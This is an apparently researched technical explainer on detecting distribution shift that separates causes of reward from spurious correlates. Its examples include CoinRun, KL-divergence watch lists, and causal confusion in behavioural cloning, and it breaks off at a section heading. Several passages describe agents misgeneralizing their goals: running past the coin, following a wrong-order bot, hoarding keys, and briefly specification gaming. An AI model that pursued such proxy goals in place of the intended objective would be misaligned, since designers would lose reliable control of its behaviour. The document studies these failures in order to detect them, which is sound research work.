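# Detecting Shift in the Causes of Reward and in Features That Only Correlate with It

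## Causes of reward and features that merely accompany it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to choose actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Problems can arise when some feature of the agent's surroundings accompanies the reward throughout training without causing it.

The game CoinRun shows this in a simple form. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents handle levels they weren't trained on. A character starts at the far left, gets past obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a single coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a version where the coin gives a reward of 10 and nothing else gives any. The coin was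 always at the right-hand end during training, but for the test they moved it to a random reachable spot. Their agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one that earned it reward.

To catch the failure before the agent acts, one has to notice that the coin is no longer at the right-hand end and know that this matters in a way that a change of scenery does not. Causal graphs make both points precise.

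### The causal graph of a CoinRun level

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes it from others. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write the rule for a variable $X_i$ as

$$X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{PA}_i$ is the set of parents of $X_i$, the variables that enter its rule directly, and $U_i$ is noise, whatever the model leaves unexplained. The sign := marks an assignment from right to left, so it can't be rearranged like an ordinary equation. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps determine.

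Seven variables are enough for CoinRun, leaving out the enemies. The length of the level, L, fixes the position of its end, W, and in training it fixes the position of the coin, C, as well. The agent's position is A. Contact, K, equals 1 when the agent is where the coin is and 0 otherwise. Arrival, E, equals 1 when the agent is at the end of the level and 0 otherwise. The reward R is 10 times K. In arrows:

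$$L \to C \to K \to R, \qquad L \to W \to E, \qquad A \to K, \qquad A \to E$$

K is the only causal parent of reward. It determines the reward directly, so setting K by hand changes the reward even when everything else is held fixed. C, A and L are causal ancestors of reward, because they affect it through other variables. E is neither a parent nor an ancestor, since no arrow leads out of it. In training, E equals K at every moment because L and A feed into both. L and A are therefore confounders of the relation between E and the reward, meaning that they are common causes of the two. E is a spurious correlate, a feature that predicts the reward in training without causing it, so the prediction can fail elsewhere. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) similarly defines spurious correlation as a non-causal correlation in the training data that changes in the test data.

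The phrase "the agent goes right" is too imprecise to separate causes of reward from features that merely accompany it. The agent's position is an ancestor of reward, and in training, putting the agent at the right-hand end does make the reward arrive. But the fact that this place is the end of the level has no influence on reward.

Showing that requires an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. An intervention on X, written do(X := x), deletes every arrow into X from the graph and leaves the others alone. If the agent is standing on the coin and somebody moves the end of the level further away, do(W := w), then E drops to 0 and the reward stays at 10. Moving the coin, do(C := c), deletes the arrow from L to C, and from then on K and E can differ. This is a decoupling, a change after which a cause of reward and its correlate no longer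 occur together. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, class moving an object as a *local intervention*, which applies a function to a single variable and takes no other variable as input. Drawing a new random position for the coin in every level gives a mixture of such interventions, if we ignore the requirement that the agent be able to reach the coin.

Observing a correlation between a variable and an outcome does not show whether setting the variable would change the outcome. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of two genes that have the same strong correlation with a trait. Knocking out gene A, a direct cause, weakens the trait, but knocking out gene B, which only shares a common cause with the trait, does not change it. They add that both genes remain useful for prediction as long as nobody interferes. A spurious correlate is likewise a good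 predictor until it stops varying with the cause.

### Why more data from the same source does not help

Only two pairs (K, E) occur in CoinRun training: (0, 0) while the agent is on its way and (1, 1) when it gets there. A reward of 10K fits these pairs exactly, and so does 10E or 10(wK + (1 − w)E) for any weight w. The usual way to separate a cause from a correlate is to hold one fixed while the other varies, but K and E never differ in training. More levels from the same generator would only add copies of the same two pairs.

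The standard safeguard in machine learning is to hold back part of the data and measure the error there. It fails here for the same reason. Both 10K and 10E have zero error on every held-out level. The theory behind the safeguard guarantees that a low error on a large enough sample means a low expected error in future, but as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out, it assumes that past and future data come independently from one distribution. The guarantee holds for both candidates as long as the coin stays in the same place. Once K and E differ in a share q of cases, the mean squared error of 10E is 100q, while that of 10K is still zero.

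*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These predictors can behave very differently once deployed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attributes the problem to estimating error only on in-domain data during training, and treats the degree of underspecification as a sign of how much arbitrary and random factors determine the outcome. A network's architecture and random initialization therefore partly determine which of these predictors training produces.

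A reinforcement learner searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and need not predict the reward, but it faces the same difficulty. *CoinRun* (2023) observes that "get the coin" and "get to the right" are the same reward function on the training levels, so the best policies for the two coincide there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the true goal as the reward the designer means the agent to pursue, and the proxy goal as a reward that favours similar behaviour in most of training. It calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level can never supply a training signal against pursuing the proxy.

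Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy goal. They assume that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible return. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment, at the true goal's expense. For example, if one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, an ε of 0.001 is enough to allow such a policy. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists, and whether training a given learner produces it depends on the learner's biases, which the theorem leaves out.

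### Unfamiliar values, decoupling and mechanism shift

A café stamps a customer's card once for each coffee and gives a free coffee for every ten stamps. One customer buys two coffees every working day, so her free coffee always comes on a Friday. The stamps cause the free coffee, while Friday only correlates with it.

She may buy forty coffees for the office in one morning. She has never had so many stamps, but the rule is the same, so she is owed four free coffees. Here the parents of reward (or its more distant ancestors) take **unfamiliar values**, but reward still depends on them in the same way. An example in CoinRun is a level much longer than any in training, with the coin still at its end.

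Or she takes Wednesday off and has eight stamps on her card on Friday. She has seen eight stamps before, and many Fridays, but never the two together. This is **decoupling**, as in the case of the moved coin. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the same distinction with pictures of shapes. If the training set holds only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, a test set with every shape in every colour breaks the correlation between shape and colour, whereas a test set with a colour that never occurred in training presents an unseen value.

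The café could also start requiring twelve stamps. The patterns of stamps and Fridays stay the same, but the rule linking stamps to the reward changes. This is a **mechanism shift**. In CoinRun, an example would be a coin that suddenly takes 10 points from the agent.

The standard vocabulary of distribution shift only partly fits these cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines a covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, and a concept shift as a change in how labels depend on inputs while the input distribution stays the same. Unfamiliar values are a covariate shift, and the twelve-stamp rule is a concept shift. Decoupling can look like either, depending on which variables we record. If we record K, the moved coin is a change in the inputs, and the reward still equals 10K. If we record only E, the chance of a reward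 on reaching the end drops sharply, as though the rules of the game had changed. A detector that monitors only the correlate would therefore report a decoupling as a mechanism shift.

Strictly speaking, a decoupling does change a mechanism, the one that places the coin. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) hold that every change in a distribution comes from a change in at least one causal mechanism, meaning the rule that produces one variable from its parents. Their *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis adds that small changes usually affect only a few mechanisms at once. Their example is weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The spread of altitudes differs between the countries, but temperature depends on altitude in close to the same way in both, so only one of the two parts of a causal description has to change. If the same data are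 described backwards, with altitude depending on temperature, neither part carries over so neatly. This is the main theoretical reason to look for novelty in causal variables, though it remains a hypothesis about what usually happens. If it holds, a change that affects many parts of a non-causal description should affect only a few parts of a causal one.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes by the component of the interaction that they alter: the initial state, the way states become observations, the execution of the policy, the dynamics, or the reward mechanism. A longer level and a moved coin both belong to the initial-state class, so the taxonomy does not separate unfamiliar values from decoupling. It also leaves open how to work out from the data which component has changed.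 A change in the reward mechanism can be impossible to see on the screen before the first reward arrives, because a coin that now subtracts points can look exactly like one that adds them.

### The target in imitation, reinforcement learning and reward modelling

Parents and correlates are always parents and correlates of something, and what that something is depends on the kind of learning.

In imitation learning, a network copies an expert, and the target is the expert's action. The target's causal parents are whatever the expert responds to. A feature that merely correlates with the target can even be an effect of it, like a dashboard light that comes on because the driver is braking.

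In reinforcement learning, the target is the reward. Richens and Everitt represent it as a utility node, whose value is computed from its parents, alongside a decision node that the agent controls. The agent's actions are therefore among the ancestors of its target, and they help determine which combinations of features appear in the data.

In reward modelling, a network learns to predict which of two behaviours a person will prefer, so its target is the preference label. The label's parents in the causal graph are whatever influenced the person's choice. If long answers sway the people comparing them, then length is a genuine cause of the label, even if the designer didn't want it to be.

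A policy or a reward model that relies on a correlate in place of a cause suffers from causal confusion.

### What ordinary novelty detection measures

A novelty score measures how unlike the training data an observation or batch of observations is, and a detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to fit the detector on recordings made under training conditions and then score every time step of a new recording. Some detectors measure the distance from the training average, and others estimate how dense the training data is around the new point. Reconstruction detectors train a network to compress and rebuild training inputs, and use the rebuilding error as the score. Disagreement detectors train several predictors on resampled data and measure how far their predictions spread. None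 of these methods needs information about what produces reward.

That is why a new wall colour and a moved coin both count as novel. The field's definitions don't help separate them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines novelty detection as finding test samples that belong to none of the training categories, but reinforcement learning data has no categories. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore propose a different division. Sensory anomalies change what the agent observes, and semantic anomalies change the dynamics of the environment. Read literally, this division makes both repainted walls and a moved coin sensory anomalies, since neither alters how the game responds to an action. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical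 Guarantees for Robot Learning*, object to detectors that flag changes indiscriminately. They argue that if a drone's policy is insensitive to colour and lighting, its detector should ignore changes in them and react to a change in the density of obstacles. A detector that works on raw pixels may even rank the two changes in the wrong order, scoring the repainted walls as more novel than the moved coin, because repainting alters most of the picture and moving the coin alters two small patches.

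The choice of variables can matter more than the choice of score. Take the distance score that Mittag and colleagues give,

$$z = (x-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where μ is the training average, Σ the covariance matrix, and λ a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Feed it just two quantities, the position of the coin and the position of the end of the level, in units of their standard deviation, with λ at 0.01. In training the two are always equal. A level one unit shorter than average, with the coin at its end, scores about 1. A level three units longer than average, again with the coin at its end, scores about 9. A level of average length with the coin one unit to the left of its usual place scores about 50, on the very first frame, although coins have often lain at that spot in shorter levels. (The 50 depends on λ, and noise in the measured positions would bring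 it down.) A coin that has started to cost points scores whatever its position scores, so the mechanism shift goes unnoticed.

If the same formula leaves out the end of the level and uses only the coin's position, which is the real cause of reward, the score for the moved coin falls from 50 to about 1. A detector that monitors only causes can miss a decoupling entirely, because the evidence is in the relation between the cause and its correlate.

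## Deciding which variables a detector should watch

An example with three yes-or-no variables and made-up numbers is small enough to show exactly which changes a detector catches or misses, depending on which variables it watches.

Let C equal 1 when the agent touches the coin, E equal 1 when the agent is at the right-hand end, and W equal 1 when the level has a background that almost never occurred in training. (In the earlier graph of a CoinRun level, contact with the coin was K, and C and W stood for positions.) The reward equals C. In training, C and E agree 99% of the time. The pair (C, E) takes the values (1, 1) and (0, 0) with probability 0.495 each, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) with probability 0.005 each. W equals 1 with probability 0.001, independently of C and E.

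### Three changes and four choices of variables

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a test distribution Q lies from the training distribution P:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The sum runs over every combination of values x. The logarithm compares how often x occurs in the test with how often it occurred in training, and the weights Q(x) average these comparisons over the test. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Swapping P and Q gives a different number, and here the divergence is always of the test relative to training. It is infinite if the test contains a combination that had zero probability in training, which is why C and E disagree 1% of the time in this example rather than never.

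In the first of three test sets, every level has the new background and nothing else changes. In the second, C and E become independent, and each equals 1 half the time. In the third, the coin is out of reach, so C is always 0, while E still equals 1 half the time.

For the independent case, all four pairs of C and E have probability 0.25, and the divergence is

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.25}{0.495} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.25}{0.005} = -0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614$$

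For the new background it is ln(1/0.001), or 6.91, because the terms for C and E cancel. The table gives the results in nats.

| Variables watched | New background | C and E decoupled | Coin out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, E and W together | 6.91 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| C alone | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| E alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C and E jointly | 0 | 1.61 | 2.31 |

A detector that monitors every variable gives its highest score to the one change that doesn't affect reward. Any threshold low enough to catch the decoupling will also flag every level whose background has changed. This can happen even if the background wasn't very rare in training. If a fifth of the training levels had it and every test level has it, the divergence is ln 5, or 1.61, the same as for the decoupling.

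A detector that watches only C, the sole parent of reward, and measures it perfectly can detect when the coin is out of reach. It scores zero on the decoupling because C equals 1 half the time both before and after the change. A detector that watches only E scores zero on all three tests.

A detector that watches C and E together does not respond to the background change but responds to both of the others. The joint score splits into two parts, one for the change in C and one for the change in how E varies with C. In the decoupled test, the first part is 0 and the second is 1.61. When the coin is out of reach, the first part is 0.69 and the second is 1.61 (their sum differs slightly from the total because of rounding). The detector can therefore report whether a parent has taken unusual values, whether its relationship with its correlate has changed, or both.

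### Why the list needs ancestors

A detector that watches C and E would warn too late, because their values aren't known until the agent has reached the coin or run past it. The positions of the coin, the agent and the end of the level are available earlier, and the first two are ancestors of reward.

A second reason to watch ancestors is that a reinforcement learner's training target is the return, the sum of its rewards over time, and the parents of the immediate reward are often not enough to predict the return. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action.

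*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies a version where the agent receives an observation, such as a picture, instead of the state. In a block MDP, each observation can come from only one state. The paper's environments share the same states, transitions and reward, but differ in how a state turns into an observation. A set of CoinRun levels that differ only in wall colour would fit, provided the whole level is in view, because two different states can produce the same picture if the coin can be off-screen.

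To decide what an agent may ignore, they use *bisimulation*, which groups states that behave alike. Two states s₁ and s₂ are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group G of bisimilar states,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(G \mid s_1,a) = P(G \mid s_2,a)$$

In any two states of the same group, the agent earns the same reward and has the same chance of moving to any given group. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that washes dishes. The position of the dishes and how dirty they are matter to the task, but the wallpaper doesn't, so two kitchens that differ only in wallpaper belong to the same group.

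Their Theorem 1 connects these groups to the causal graph. It assumes the block structure, that variables at one time step affect only the reward at that step and the state at the next, and that each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable. Under these assumptions, two observations are bisimilar in every environment of the family if they agree on the variables that the reward is a function of and on all ancestors of those variables in the graph of transitions, even if they differ on the rest.

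The proof uses the fact that the chosen set contains the parents of all its members. The set's present values, together with the action, therefore determine the reward and the probabilities of the set's next values. Variables outside the set cannot affect either, now or at any later step. A set that contains only the parents of reward lacks this property, because a parent's next value may depend on a variable outside the set.

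In the CartPole benchmark, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Zhang and colleagues note that the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. Suppose the pole leans by 2 degrees in two recordings, but is at rest in one and falling at 100 degrees per second in the other. The reward at that moment is the same, but a tenth of a second later the falling pole leans by at least 12 degrees. A detector that watches only position and angle gives both recordings the same score at 2 degrees, when a warning would be useful.

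*General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly shows that an optimal myopic agent, which considers only the immediate reward, does not need to learn the transition probabilities. For such an agent, watching the parents of reward would be enough.

Other papers reach the same criterion. *AdaCred* (Kumawat and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) proves that the smallest set of hidden state variables sufficient for learning a policy consists of those with an edge to the reward or a directed path to a future reward. *AdaRL* (2021) applies the same test to quantities that differ between domains. Both proofs assume faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent in the data only if the graph implies it, not because their effects happen to cancel. In rare cases, an ancestor of the reward does not matter. For example, Richens and Everitt describe a variable that changes the spread of an agent's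 utility but not its average, so an agent that maximises the average has no use for it.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues restrict their theorem to cases where the interventions that distinguish the environments fall outside the ancestors of reward. A mixture of dry and icy floors would violate this restriction, because the same position and speed lead to different next positions depending on the floor. Moving the coin before a level starts is less of a problem, because it changes a starting value but no transition rule, and the definition of bisimulation doesn't involve starting values.

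### How far back to go

Each ancestor of the reward has its own causes. In CoinRun, the coin's position depends on the length of the level, which depends on the level generator's random seed. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (Xu, Maasch and Gan, 2026) gives a rule for where to stop tracing causes if the causal graph over time is already known. The rule builds a list of variables for each time step, working backwards from the last. Each list contains the parents of that step's reward, the parents of variables that are new at the next step, and any present or past variable already on the next step's list. A listed variable's own causes can be left out unless they also affect the reward by another route. The list for CoinRun would therefore include the coin's position but not the length of the level.

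That saves an agent work, but it can keep a detector from noticing a shift. The coin has moved if its position no longer fits the length of the level. If the list leaves out both the length and the end of the level, the detector has nothing to compare the coin's position with.

The same danger arises when a network learns a state representation from images. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, show that preserving rewards and transitions is enough to separate the state from noise, without splitting the state into single variables. An optimal policy doesn't need that split, and neither does KL divergence, which is unchanged by any invertible recoding of the variables. But "noise" here means anything that doesn't help predict future reward and state, which may include the appearance of the end of the level. A representation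 that is ideal for the agent may therefore lack the correlate that the detector needs.

### Trusting the reward and trusting the policy

An alarm can be a reason to check whether the designed reward (the function the designer wrote) still matches the intended reward (the function that would express what the designer wanted). Separately, it can be a reason to check whether the policy will still pursue the designed reward.

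In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish specification gaming, where the designer's specification has an unforeseen flaw, from goal misgeneralization, where the specification is correct. In one of their examples, an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and kept accumulating negative reward, even though it could observe its reward. The reward function was correct throughout, but the relation between the bot's path and the correct order had changed.

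In the made-up example, a reward equal to C is still correct after C and E decouple, because the designer still wants the agent to touch the coin. A policy that heads for the coin also keeps working, and only a policy that relies on E fails. When the coin is out of reach, the reward is still correct, but no policy can earn it.

Now suppose the designer wanted the agent to touch the coin but wrote the reward as E, perhaps because the agent's position was easier to read from the game. The designed and intended rewards differ in 1% of cases in training and in half of cases after the decoupling. This time the reward itself is wrong, so even a policy that pursues it perfectly will go wrong. The failure doesn't show up in the measured reward, because the agent still collects it at the end of the level.

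More training with the same reward on decoupled levels can help if only the policy has failed. If the reward has failed, this training reinforces the wrong goal, so someone has to correct the reward first. *CoinRun* describes an agent that asks for this correction. It forms two hypotheses about the true reward from its training data and shows a person an image for each. After the person chooses one, the agent trains on the new levels with its estimate of that reward.

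### Which correlates the policy relies on

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines precisely what it means for a policy to rely on a variable. A policy *responds* to a variable X if some intervention on X changes its decision in at least one situation, with all the noise held fixed. An observation is *material* if the best achievable utility falls when the agent can no longer use it. Materiality depends on the task, so one can often rule it out from the causal graph. Whether a particular policy responds to a variable depends on what it learned, so one has to test the policy to find out.

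A policy can respond to a variable it never observes. Everitt and colleagues consider a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attends, so a predictor that uses the school responds to race. So a correlate on the watch list doesn't have to be one of the network's inputs.

The obvious guess about which correlate an agent follows may also be wrong. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their CoinRun agent was moving right or moving towards the wall at the end of the level, and their experiments supported moving right. For that agent, whether the coin lies off the path to the right therefore matters more than whether the wall looks familiar.

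Sometimes the agent's own behaviour creates the correlate, so studying the level generator won't reveal it. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, built a maze with two goals, where a green or purple signal determines which goal gives a reward of +1 and which a penalty of −1. The agent sees the signal only at the start, and after that only its own location, although it can remember the past. Once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, its location is enough to identify the right goal, and it can forget the signal. When the researchers added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other, the trained agents could no longer choose the correct goal. After such a slip, the agent has seen both the signal and the location before, but not together.

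Agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, performed better on the ice at first, then worse as they committed to fixed paths. A watch list based on an early version of the policy could therefore miss a correlate that the final version relies on.

A policy can also go wrong by pursuing a genuine cause of reward too far. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had the reverse. In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. Keys cause reward in both settings, but only while chests remain to be opened. A detector for this agent should therefore watch the number of keys relative to the number of chests. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly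 bases its abstractions on the effects of particular values of a variable rather than on whole variables.

There is some evidence that networks perform better with inputs they don't strictly need. Xu and colleagues compared a network that received only their minimal state with one that received everything from a window of recent time steps. The network with only the minimal state did worse in three of four settings on synthetic data. They suggest that the redundant variables carry statistical information that helps a network estimate returns from limited data. If that is right, ordinary training encourages the use of correlates even when all the causes are available.

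Even the background can matter. When Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere-visiting agent's view vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. The reward was still correct, and the agent wasn't pursuing a wrong goal, since it did nothing coherent. A new background could do the same to a policy whose vision depends on familiar colours, so the score of 6.91 in the table is a false alarm only for a policy that doesn't respond to W.

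### A rule for the watch list

The watch list should start with the parents of the intended reward, followed by ancestors whose present values still affect later rewards, and then correlates that the trained policy responds to or that the written reward uses in place of what the designer wanted. The detector should score these variables jointly, because when they decouple, each can still look normal on its own.

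For a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level, the detector's list would contain the positions of the coin, the agent and the end of the level, the agent's speed, and the obstacles and enemies. The list omits wall colour if repainting the walls doesn't change the agent's actions. For an agent that has learned to head for the coin, the list can also omit the position of the end of the level, unless the written reward depends on it.

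Comparing several training environments can help identify the causal parents and ancestors of reward, but finding the correlates requires tests on the trained policy. A detector can score doubtful variables separately so that a new background doesn't dominate the score for C and E.

Variables that never changed during training are harder to decide on. Zhang and colleagues show that adding such a variable to the causes of reward gives a set that works just as well in every training environment but may fail once the variable changes. We can't tell from the training data whether such a variable belongs on the list, so we have to decide using knowledge of the task or an experiment that makes the variable change.

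## Testing policies copied from demonstrations for reliance on correlates

In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns from recordings of an expert to predict the expert's actions from what the expert saw. Nothing in this training separates the causes of an action from its correlates.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training error, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the car drives on.

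### How past actions become correlates of present ones

The light is on in a given frame because the driver braked a moment earlier, and the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action together as a confounder, since the pair influences every part of the present observation. A feature that does not directly cause the present action can therefore still predict it well. The car's speed and its recent positions carry much the same information as the light.

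Suppose a driver switches between accelerator and brake once every 50 frames. A rule that repeats the driver's previous action matches 49 of every 50 frames, so it is 98% accurate on held-out recordings without using any information about the road. But when the rule controls the car, the previous action is its own, so if it starts by accelerating, it never brakes.

In the recordings, the previous action was correlated with the traffic because the driver was watching the road. In deployment, the agent acts instead of the driver, and that correlation breaks down. The agent's own actions cause this shift, and it can happen even on a road that looks exactly like the ones in the recordings.

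### More information and worse driving

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues tested for this on five tasks: MountainCar, where a weak car must rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the CONFOUNDED condition, the imitator also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra input number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. In the ORIGINAL condition, random noise replaced the number, and the game screen had no symbol. The networks had the same architecture in both conditions and learned from the same demonstrations.

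Every network reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the ORIGINAL imitators approached the expert's reward. The CONFOUNDED imitators either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never caught up. In Pong, the CONFOUNDED imitators had a lower held-out loss than the ORIGINAL ones but earned less reward.

The researchers planted the correlate themselves, so these experiments show that the failure can happen but not how common it is. For a more natural case, they reproduced results from Wang, Devin and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V (*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). Some networks received the car's recent path as well as the current view.

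| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity falls as a network gives higher probability to the expert's actions. The network with history predicted the expert better than the one without, but it drove little more than half as far and had about twice as many collisions. de Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that the problem is common in realistic settings. That seems a little too strong, since the claim rests on a single comparison and the ranges for interventions and collisions overlap.

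A policy copied from demonstrations may be relying on a correlate if adding an input lowers its validation loss but makes it perform worse when deployed. Ordinary overfitting would raise the validation loss. To check for this symptom, testers train the policy with and without the suspect input and run both versions, which requires a simulator or a setting where failure is safe. They also have to suspect the right input.

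*BPP* (2026), which proposes giving robots only a few key frames from their past, notes that most high-performing robot policies use the current observation alone, and that adding history still often makes them perform worse.

### Compounding errors

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, deny that these failures are causal errors. They point out that the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is in the data. State and action are confounded only if setting the state by hand would give a different distribution of expert actions from the one observed in that state, and they found no such case in the 2019 experiments. Cloning recovers the expert's policy if there are unlimited demonstrations covering every situation and the network can represent that policy. On their account, the failures occur because an imperfect network makes a few mistakes,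 and each mistake changes its next input.

These mistakes can compound because one early mistake may lead to states that the expert never demonstrated. If the network errs with probability ε per step over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²ε instead of Tε. For 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **Easy:** the network can represent the expert's policy, so more data drives the error towards zero.
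- **Goldilocks:** the network can't represent it exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the imitator will reach. A simulator can then show which demonstrations deserve more weight, without further help from the expert.
- **Hard:** the network can't represent the policy, and the imitator reaches states that the expert never visited. Only further questions to the expert prevent the quadratic growth.

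They found that the usual benchmarks are easy. Plain cloning from 25 demonstrations matched the expert's score of 500 on CartPole, and scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues, among others, had reported poor cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different kinds of network. Some of the failures reported in 2019 may have come from how the policies were trained.

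But their guarantee needs demonstrations that cover every situation, and demonstrations often don't. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, describe a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup which always stands next to a bowl. Reaching for the cup and reaching for the spot beside the bowl fit every demonstration equally well. In the linear case, if weights W* reproduce the human's actions, so do the weights W* + V for any V with

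$$[X\,Y]\,V = 0$$

where the rows of [X Y] are the robot's training inputs. When the bowl moves, the product is no longer zero and the two sets of weights give different actions. As with extra CoinRun levels, more demonstrations from the same source leave V undetermined.

More recently, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) replied in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, where they argued that the hazard persists whether one calls it causal confusion or covariate shift. They keep a large robot policy fixed and train a small network to correct it, using data from moments when a human operator takes over. The small network's target is the operator's action minus the large policy's action. If the small network also receives the large policy's action as an input, it can copy that action with the sign reversed, but it must then learn the operator's whole action from the images.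 On a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large policy succeeded 57.5% of the time alone, 40% with a correction network that received its action, and 95% with one that didn't.

Guo and colleagues prove that the first kind of correction network faces the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch, and they say no amount of data removes the shortcut. They are right about the shortcut, but this doesn't refute Spencer and colleagues, because a large enough network with enough takeovers could still learn the operator's actions well. The harm therefore still comes from a small network and few examples. The cup and bowl example is a better counterexample to Spencer and colleagues' claim.

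The distinction affects when a detector must run. A cup away from its bowl is visible before the robot moves, so a check on the first frame can catch it. A car that repeats its own mistakes starts out in an ordinary scene, so the detector has to compare the previous action with the state of the road throughout the drive.

### Missing information

Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning fails even with unlimited data if an unrecorded factor influences both the states and the expert's actions.

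*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) splits the unrecorded influences into those the expert knows about and those the expert doesn't. In its airline pricing example, experts account for seasonal demand, which is missing from the data, so an imitator lacks a real cause of their decisions. Operating costs that the experts don't know when they set the profit margin also shift the actual prices, which creates a misleading correlation between past and present prices.

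They assume that this second kind of noise simply adds to the expert's action, and that the noise at one step is independent of the noise k steps earlier. The history up to k steps ago then says something about the present state and nothing about the present noise. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. Write aₜ for the recorded action, hₜ for the history up to the present and π for the imitator's policy. The method looks for a policy that satisfies

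$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0$$

so that its errors average to zero after any given earlier history. In practice, a model first learns to generate the k missing steps from the earlier history, and the policy then trains on what the model generates.

In a simulated ticket market, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, plain cloning did little better than acting at random, while this method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as k grew. By k = 20 it did about as well as an older method that ignores what only the expert knows, because a history that ends 20 steps ago carries little information about present demand. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers generally can't verify the right k from the data.

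### Choosing among masks

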